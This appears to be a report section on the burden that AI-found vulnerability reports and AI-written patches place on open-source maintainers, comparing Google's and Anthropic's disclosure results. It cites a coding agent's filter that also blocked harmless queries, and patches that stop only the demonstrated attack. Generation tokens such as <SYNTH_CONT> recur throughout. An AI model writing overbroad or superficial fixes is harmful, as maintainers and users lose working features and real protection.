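The first problem AI caused for maintainers was reports of flaws that didn't exist. Curl, a program for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the reports it received in 2025, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. By October, Stenberg said the project was instead receiving many high-quality reports. The encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97% of its reports.

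Reports of real flaws take longer to deal with than invented ones because someone has to fix the flaws. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the cloud storage copying program rclone, said in comments quoted by Willison (2026) in August that the project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub was also taking three or four weeks to assign CVE identifiers, up from two or three days, so rclone was releasing fixes before the identifiers arrived.

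Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, estimate that a developer needs between one and eight hours to evaluate each report. They wrote this guide in May for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, two Linux Foundation groups. The estimate comes from maintainers' experience rather than a measured sample. Applied to rclone, it gives:

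40 reports × 1 to 8 hours = 40 to 320 hours a month

The upper figure is about two full-time jobs, before anyone has written a fix.

Many of those hours go to duplicate reports, because people who run the same tools on the same code tend to find the same flaws. A maintainer can't just discard the second report, because it may describe a different route to the same function. AI tools also tend to exaggerate severity, because they have no information about how a particular company has installed the software.

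Aniszczyk and colleagues advise projects to state in advance which uses they support and which setups they consider unsafe. A maintainer can then reject a report that assumes an attacker already controls the machine without writing a new explanation each time. OpenClaw's policy excludes some reports in this way. Aniszczyk and colleagues also advise finders to send a private demonstration, a proposed patch and a test, and to disclose how they used AI. They suggest that projects use AI to sort reports and detect duplicates, but many maintainers lack access to the best models or the money to run them.

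Bounties used to pay mainly for finding flaws, but findings are no longer scarce. Google's programme for open-source software and GitHub's own bounty now require reports to include proof that the flaw is real. This should remove many invented flaws, though nobody has measured its effect. But an agent can write a working demonstration of a real flaw in minutes. Lbath and colleagues would rather funders paid for review, patches and backports than for more findings. That seems a better use of the money for open-source agent projects, where a volunteer may have to do all three.

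### What AI-written patches get wrong

Holt (2026), a volunteer operating-system developer, complains that people who find flaws publish them while maintainers are at their day jobs, and says these people should at least use their AI to include a possible patch. May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replies that a simple patch can look good but hide a serious flaw. May's example is from 2006, when a Debian developer removed some lines from the encryption library OpenSSL because a checking tool had flagged them. The lines supplied most of the randomness for secret keys, so for almost two years attackers could guess keys made on Debian systems. A coding agent that tries to silence a warning could easily make the same mistake.

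A correct security patch has to remove the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else. An agent can check whether the original attack still works and whether the project's existing tests pass, but a patch can pass both checks and still block only the demonstrated attack or break a feature that has no test. For example, the word filter that a coding agent wrote for LlamaIndex also stopped harmless queries.

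| Evidence about AI-written patches | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of real CVEs | Three recent models repaired 80% to 84% | Real projects may have poorer tests |
| Patches offered through Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits programme | Maintainers merged 69% | Maintainers can accept a faulty patch |
| OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partners | Partners withdrew 0.53% of fixes | An incomplete fix may break nothing and stay in place |
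| A language model that judged fixes on a benchmark | It agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases | It was wrong about the rest, or the reader was |

These results are much better than the 26% that Ma and colleagues measured for flaws involving a language model, the kind most specific to agent frameworks. Lbath and colleagues also cite a report by the security company 1Password, which found that patches for complex new flaws often contain defects of their own.

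People also write incomplete fixes. An older study of 4,080 security fixes found that about 7% did not fully remove the flaw, a much smaller share than in Shen and colleagues' sample of agent applications. A maintainer should therefore review an AI-written patch as carefully as one from a stranger. The patch still saves the maintainer time if it points to the right part of the code and includes a test that fails without the fix.

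### How Google and Anthropic deliver their findings

Google and Anthropic both search other people's open-source code with AI. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep. Anthropic uses its own models, including Mythos, which Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes as available only to selected companies and vetted researchers through Project Glasswing. Their reports have had very different results:

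| Source of the reports | Reports sent | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues, who collected these figures, class Google's reports as curated and Anthropic's as bulk. Invalid findings cannot explain much of the gap, because independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos findings they assessed. Maintainers may also not have had time to fix some of Anthropic's more recent reports. Human review probably helps, since maintainers fixed a much larger share of the reviewed reports, but the two groups of reports may differ in severity or in which projects received them.

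Bulk reports had low repair rates even before language models were involved. Developers fixed 26% of the reports from an automated Linux kernel tester within 90 days. The number of fixes and the remaining backlog also matter, along with the share fixed. Anthropic's reports led to 629 fixes, more than seven times as many as Big Sleep's, but left maintainers with 4,458 flaws still to repair or reject.

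Google and Anthropic have begun to offer more than vulnerability reports. Google's CodeMender, an agent that writes and tests patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic launched a vulnerability search service that projects have to opt into, which at least lets maintainers decide whether they have time to deal with the results.

The usual 90-day disclosure deadline works poorly when a laboratory has thousands of flaws to report. If it published every report that passed the deadline, attackers would learn of many unfixed flaws, many of them in projects whose maintainers never had a realistic chance to respond. The laboratory could avoid much of this by sending each project only as many reports as its maintainers can handle, starting with the most severe, and including a tested patch with each.
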